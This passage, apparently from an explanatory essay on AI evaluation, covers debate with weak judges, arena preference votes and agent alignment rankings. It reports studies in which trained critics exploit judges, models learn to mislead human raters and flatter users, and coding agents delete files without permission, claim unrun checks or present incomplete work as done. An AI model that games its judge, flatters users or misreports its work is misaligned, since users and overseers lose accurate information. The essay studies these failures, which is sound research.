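| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 7.3 to 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

(The range for the third pairing reflects two versions of the judge's instructions, and the last two gains are within chance error.)

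Debate helped in the three pairings where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less of the work once it had a critic's opinion to summarize. Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting wrong answers they would otherwise have accepted. Further rounds of argument added nothing, which fits the earlier signs that refutation matters less than it does in the original theory.

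Five pairings aren't enough to show which condition matters most. The three pairings that benefited were also the most capable. In a June 2026 update to *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and colleagues added mathematics problems and described the dividing line as a minimum level of judge capability.

### When winning means exploiting the judge

A critic that always argues against the proposed answer has its own a and b. It wins a share a of debates when the answer really is wrong, and a share b when the answer is right. If a share q of the proposed answers are correct, then

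critic's win rate = (1 − q) × a + q × b

judge accuracy = (1 − q) × a + q × (1 − b)

Suppose 75% of the answers are correct, and a critic wins 70% of debates about wrong answers (a = 0.7) and 20% of debates about correct ones (b = 0.2). The critic wins 32.5% of its debates overall, and the judge is right 77.5% of the time. If training raises a to 0.9 and b to 0.6, the critic's win rate more than doubles to 67.5%, but judge accuracy falls to 52.5%. Accuracy falls because the critic, although it catches more real errors, also persuades the judge to reject many more correct answers.

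Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. They had an answer key but used it only to measure the results. Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to make the judge accept wrong answers. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the model kept its accuracy. The best accuracy was 72.6% without debate, 74.7% with debate, and 77.3% with training on the answer key, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the first and the last.

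This success depended on limiting what the critic could do. In early trials without a word limit, the critic learned to win almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training teaches players to exploit the judge by default, unless developers restrict them. They limited critiques to 150 words, which worked but left less room to explain a subtle error. They cite a similar experiment from the same year in which the model's answers improved while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

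Telling the critic to be honest didn't help. In one version, its instructions were to confirm correct solutions and criticize only real flaws, but its reward still depended on the judge rejecting the solution. After training, it behaved no differently from a critic told to argue against every solution.

In another test, the critic learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when the researchers trained it to do so, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. A low value of a can therefore result from a judge that is hard to persuade, not only from a poor debater.

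Kenton and colleagues also tried pairwise comparison as a reward, showing the judge two solutions and asking which was better. The model learned to exploit this judge faster than it did a judge that assessed a single solution, because the pairwise judge chose partly for reasons other than correctness. This was a small side experiment, but it is directly relevant to training models to win pairwise votes.

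Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata argued in 2026 that dishonest debaters could win by exploiting a judge's systematic errors, even under more elaborate forms of debate, and that more varied juries might reduce the risk. The mixed panels in the study by Carro and colleagues offer some early support for varied juries. But those debaters had fixed claims to defend, so the result doesn't show how a mixed jury would perform against a debater trained to exploit its errors.

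### Designing an interpretable rating

Each debater should defend both answers to every question, against the same opponents. Otherwise its win rate depends on how often it was given the true side. The debater with a = 0.8 and b = 0.4 wins 60% of its debates if it has the true side in half of them, but 70% if it has the true side in three quarters. Against an average opponent, that would raise its apparent lead from 70 Elo points to 147. Debaters should also either write simultaneously, with the judge seeing each debate in both orders, or speak first equally often.

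Researchers can calculate a, b and the judge's accuracy only for questions with known answers. Without those answers, a rating shows only which debater the judge preferred. For moral and political questions, researchers can still report results separately for each position, and for debaters arguing with and against their own view, as Carro and colleagues did in 2025. Researchers should also report which position the judge picks before hearing any debate.

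A baseline without debate matters just as much when the answers are known. Suppose a judge can answer 70% of the questions correctly alone and ignores the debaters. Every debater will then have a = 0.7 and b = 0.3, and the judge will be right 70% of the time, although the debates contributed nothing. GPT-5.2 was right 90.4% of the time after the 2026 debates, compared with 76% for the language-model judge in the short-story experiment. But debate had added only about 6 points to GPT-5.2's accuracy, compared with 28 points for the other judge.

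Estimating judge accuracy also requires enough debates on each side. With 100 independent debates on each side, the judge accuracy for a debater with a = 0.8 and b = 0.4 has a 95% interval of about ±6 percentage points. With ten on each side, the interval is about ±20 points, so 20 debates couldn't reliably distinguish this debater from one with a = b = 0.6. If the judge alone would be right 60% of the time, debates with the first debater raise the judge's accuracy by 10 points and debates with the second lower it by 10 points, even though both debaters win 60% of the time.

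## Whether arena votes reward honest answers

Debate researchers can choose questions with known answers, but Arena's visitors ask whatever they like, and usually nobody checks the two answers before the vote. A model's score can therefore rise because its answers are true or because they merely look true.

An answer is accurate if it is true, while a model is honest if it says what it takes to be true. A model can honestly repeat a wrong date from an old encyclopedia, but it is dishonest if it praises a business plan it rated as hopeless in its private notes, even if the plan later succeeds. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

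A voter who can't check an answer can reward only the appearance of accuracy and calibration. Exact dates and links make an answer look accurate, and a firm tone makes its confidence look well founded. Even an expert can't judge calibration from one answer. A wrong answer given with 70% confidence may still come from a well-calibrated model, since 30% of such answers should be wrong.

### How many errors voters must catch

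Suppose a confident model is wrong on 30% of questions, a cautious model is wrong on 10%, and their errors are independent. Voters notice a share d of all errors. A voter who notices an error in only one answer picks the other. Otherwise, the voter picks the more confident answer.

The cautious model then wins only when the voter notices an error in the confident answer and none in the cautious one, which happens in 0.3d × (1 − 0.1d) of votes. Even if voters notice every error (d = 1), the cautious model wins only 27% of votes. The confident model ranks first for every d, because usually neither answer contains an error and tone decides the vote.

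Real voters don't always go for the more confident answer. Let c be the share who do when errors don't settle the matter. Then

confident model's win rate = y + c × (1 − x − y)

where x = 0.3d(1 − 0.1d) is the share of votes in which the voter notices an error only in the confident answer, and y = 0.1d(1 − 0.3d) is the same for the cautious answer. Setting the win rate to 50% gives the value of d at which the two models draw level:

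| Voters who pick the confident answer when errors don't decide (c) | Errors that voters must notice before the cautious model leads (d) |
|---|---|
| 52% | 19% |
| 55% | 42% |
| 60% | 74% |
| 65% | 99% |
| 70% | Even 100% is not enough |

If c is 60% and voters notice half of all errors, the confident model wins 53% of votes and leads by 22 Elo points, although it makes three times as many mistakes.

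This problem gets worse as models improve, because fewer errors remain to outweigh voters' mild preference for confidence. If the error rates fall to 6% and 2%, the confident model stays ahead whenever c is above about 52%, even if voters notice every error.

The calculation also assumes that voters notice errors equally often in both models' answers. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found that an assertive tone made people perceive fewer factual errors. Suppose c is 55%. If voters notice 60% of each model's errors, the cautious model leads with 52% of the vote. But if they notice 40% of the confident model's errors and 80% of the cautious model's, the confident model leads with 52%.

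### Citations that don't support the claim

Links to sources should make errors easier to notice if voters open them. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes on answers from 13 AI models, nearly all with web search. Visitors asked their own questions in a separate tab of Chatbot Arena between 18 March and 8 May 2025. They tended to prefer answers with more citations.

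To see whether citation quality mattered, the researchers took about 800 conversations and had a language model split each answer into claims. The model compared each claim with its cited page and decided whether the page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. The researchers then added the number of citations of each type to a Bradley–Terry model.

Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. Between equal models, an answer one unit ahead on the study's normalised scale for either type of citation would get about 57% of the votes. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

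This is good evidence that voters seldom check citations but weaker evidence that they reward false answers, because a true claim can have an irrelevant link beside it. Answers with more citations also contain more claims, and voters may have liked the extra content. The analysis is correlational, as Miroyan and colleagues stress, and contradictions may have been too rare in 800 conversations to reveal an effect.

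An older check, in Chiang and colleagues' 2024 paper on Chatbot Arena, compared users' votes on a sample of answer pairs with the choices of experts who looked up the facts first. The experts agreed with the site's voters in 72% to 83% of cases, which was 5 to 10 percentage points less often than they agreed with each other. The researchers attributed the gap mostly to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. The agreement rate may overstate how well voters catch errors, because every sampled pair set GPT-4-Turbo against a clearly weaker model, and a voter can miss an error and still choose correctly when one answer is much better.

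Training a model to win approval can make its errors harder to notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models on human-style feedback and then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer was right. The training made the models more convincing but no more accurate. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on reading questions and 18.3% on programming problems, which corresponds to a lower d in the example above.

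Companies train models for arena votes. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that, according to an LMArena statement quoted by Willison (2025), was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta's public version later ranked far lower. The difference shows that a company can gain many places by tuning a model to voters' tastes, but it doesn't show that the customised version was less accurate.

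### Flattery

Flattery is a more direct threat to honesty, because a model may give a flattering answer even when it could give the right one. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) studied the kind of human votes that companies use for training and found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer won. People also sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. The more recent experiments with agreeable assistants, described earlier, fit this pattern.

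A small preference for agreement could matter on a leaderboard. If users reveal their opinion in a fifth of questions, and the agreeing answer wins 60% of the votes on those questions, a model that always agrees wins 52% overall against an otherwise equal rival. This is a lead of 14 Elo points, twice the gap between the top two models on the Text board in November 2026.

The best-known case of flattery comes from ChatGPT, not from an arena. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the new version flattered users so heavily that the company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI said the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other changes. It believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and said user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

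OpenAI had some warning before the release, because expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the small number of users in a trial seemed to like it, and the company had no specific test for flattery, so it went ahead. Nobody can work out from this episode how much flattery raises a model's Elo rating, because thumbs-up feedback differs from pairwise votes and OpenAI changed several things at once. But it is a clear case of early users approving of behaviour that the company soon decided was unacceptable.

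### Where votes follow the facts

Votes should track correctness best when users can test an answer. Users can check whether code runs, so d is high. Arena reported some evidence for this in November 2026. Its researchers trained a model with rewards from AI agents that tried out applications, and the model gained 50 Arena points, equivalent to a 57% win rate against its earlier version. Voters apparently liked the applications better after this training, although such a reward may also favour a clear layout.

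There is similar evidence for factual questions. Miroyan and colleagues entered Gemini 2.5 Pro in the ordinary Text Arena both with and without web search, and removed the citations so that voters couldn't reward the links. Over 544 comparisons, the version with search won 143, the version without it won 156, and 245 were ties. But on questions that asked for a fact, voters preferred the version with search (p = 0.012).

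The study's overall p-values match one-sided tests, so the two-sided p-value for factual questions is probably about 0.024, still significant. Voters may have rewarded precision rather than truth, since the answers that used the web typically contained more names, dates and statistics. But length mattered less on factual questions in Search Arena, where its coefficient was 0.156 against 0.334 overall, so people who want a single fact seem harder to impress with a long answer.

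Experts can notice errors that other voters would miss. Wu and colleagues quote a clinician on MedArena who rejected an answer because it invented a feature in an image of brain tissue, and another who suspected that a cited reference didn't exist. Most clinicians who explained their votes gave reasons other than accuracy, but they may still have cared most about accuracy. When both answers are correct, even a clinician who always puts accuracy first has to choose on detail or clarity.

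Arena scores also correlate strongly with tests that have answer keys. *MixEval* (2024) matched real users' questions with similar ones from existing benchmarks, and the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.96 with Chatbot Arena's. This is strong evidence that arena votes can tell very good models from poor ones, but much weaker evidence that they can distinguish between models near the top.

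Suppose ability varies across a whole leaderboard with a standard deviation of 100 Elo points, and voters' tastes in style add an unrelated 30. The correlation between ability and score is then

100 / √(100² + 30²) = 0.96

Among the top models, ability might vary by only 10 points. If voters' tastes in style still add 30 points of variation, the correlation between ability and arena score falls to 10 / √(10² + 30²) = 0.32. The same voters can therefore rank a large leaderboard well by ability and still order its top ten mostly by style.

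### Checking the claims

Arena has labelled more than 2 million claims for the ranking mentioned earlier, which combines votes with fact checks. The claims come from about 130,000 comparisons in Text Arena and 40,000 in Search Arena. Arena counts a claim as factual if credible online sources support it, according to its *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026). Readers have to switch the ranking on.

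The fact checks have a default weight of 25%. Arena argues that this makes it practically impossible for an unfactual model to come first. But if the combined result for two models is a simple weighted average, a model that wins 60% of the votes stays ahead as long as it wins more than 20% of the factual comparisons:

0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%

The weight has more effect near the top, where votes are close. A model that wins 51% of the votes loses its lead if it wins fewer than 47% of the factual comparisons.

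This ranking measures accuracy more directly than votes do, but not honesty, because it counts a lucky guess as a true claim and an honest mistake as a false one. Checks against the internet also can't settle some questions people ask, such as whether a user's unpublished essay is any good.

### Arena's Alignment Index

Dishonesty is easier to detect in agents, AI models that carry out tasks with tools such as a command line, because they leave a record of what they did. If an agent reports that all tests passed but the log contains no test runs, a reader can tell that the report is false without knowing the right answer.

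Arena launched its Alignment Index, which compares 27 models over 90,000 real sessions, on 8 October 2026. The index covers unauthorised actions, false attribution (crediting something to the wrong source) and deceptive completion (presenting unfinished work as done). Arena found that newer generations did better, but even the best models still deleted files without permission and claimed to have run checks they hadn't.

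Arena's agent boards don't use pairwise votes. As Arena explained when it introduced them in June 2026, the site assigns a model to each session at random and records outcomes for that session alone. A model's effect on an outcome is

effect = average outcome with this model − average outcome across all models

with weights that correct for some models being drawn more often than others. Random assignment means that no model gets systematically harder tasks or more forgiving users. Recent sessions count for more, so the ranking can keep up as new models arrive and users' tasks change.

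Even with random assignment, an outcome can depend on users' approval. The first agent ranking averaged five signals. Three came from users: whether they pressed the approve button, whether they praised or complained, and whether they accepted a correction. The other two came from the agent's log: how quickly it recovered from command errors and whether it called tools that didn't exist. A user who doesn't know that part of a job is missing may well approve it. Arena calls it "bluffing" when an agent presents incomplete work as complete, and describes this as rarer than openly incomplete work but more consequential. The Alignment Index adds a measure of such behaviour that doesn't require the user to notice it.

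It also orders models differently from a ranking of ability. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers in October. On Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) of 22 November, Claude Opus 5.5 was second, but GPT-6.1 Sol was thirteenth and Grok 4.7 was outside the top fifteen. The comparison is rough because the boards cover different dates, models and tasks.

Serious failures are rare, which makes it hard to rank models by how often they occur. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. In one milder-looking example, an agent said it had converted a set of tests after deleting one that it couldn't convert. If the 90,000 sessions in Arena's index were spread evenly across models, each would have about 3,300, and a 2% failure rate would have a 95% interval of about ±0.5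 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a 2% rate from 4%, but not from 2.5%.

An agent that gives a false report may be lying, or it may have lost track of what it did in a long session. According to Arena, about a third of recent agent sessions ended with at least 128,000 tokens of input. The result is the same for the user, but a developer would fix poor memory and deliberate deception in different ways.

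### Flattery and calibration need their own tests

*Behavioural AI Safety Evaluations*, a public leaderboard, tests whether a chatbot flatters its user and whether it admits that it doesn't know something, neither of which the Alignment Index measures. It covers 37 behaviours, and its honesty category includes admitting uncertainty, not making things up and accepting corrections gracefully. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) describes an evaluation of 37 behaviours that puts models under pressure over several turns. Models have little chance to give in to pressure before most arena votes, since only 22.4% of Search Arena's conversations went beyond a single exchange. But the evaluators write the scenarios and decide what counts as good behaviour, so a high score may not carry over to the situations that real users create.

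Calibration requires questions with known answers and a model that states its confidence as a number. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 to grade weather forecasts, charges a penalty of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model with a 70% chance of being right expects a penalty of

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

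if it says 70%, and 0.30 if it claims to be certain. No other stated confidence has a lower expected penalty than the true 70%. With voters who like confidence and can't check the answer, the same model would do better to claim certainty.
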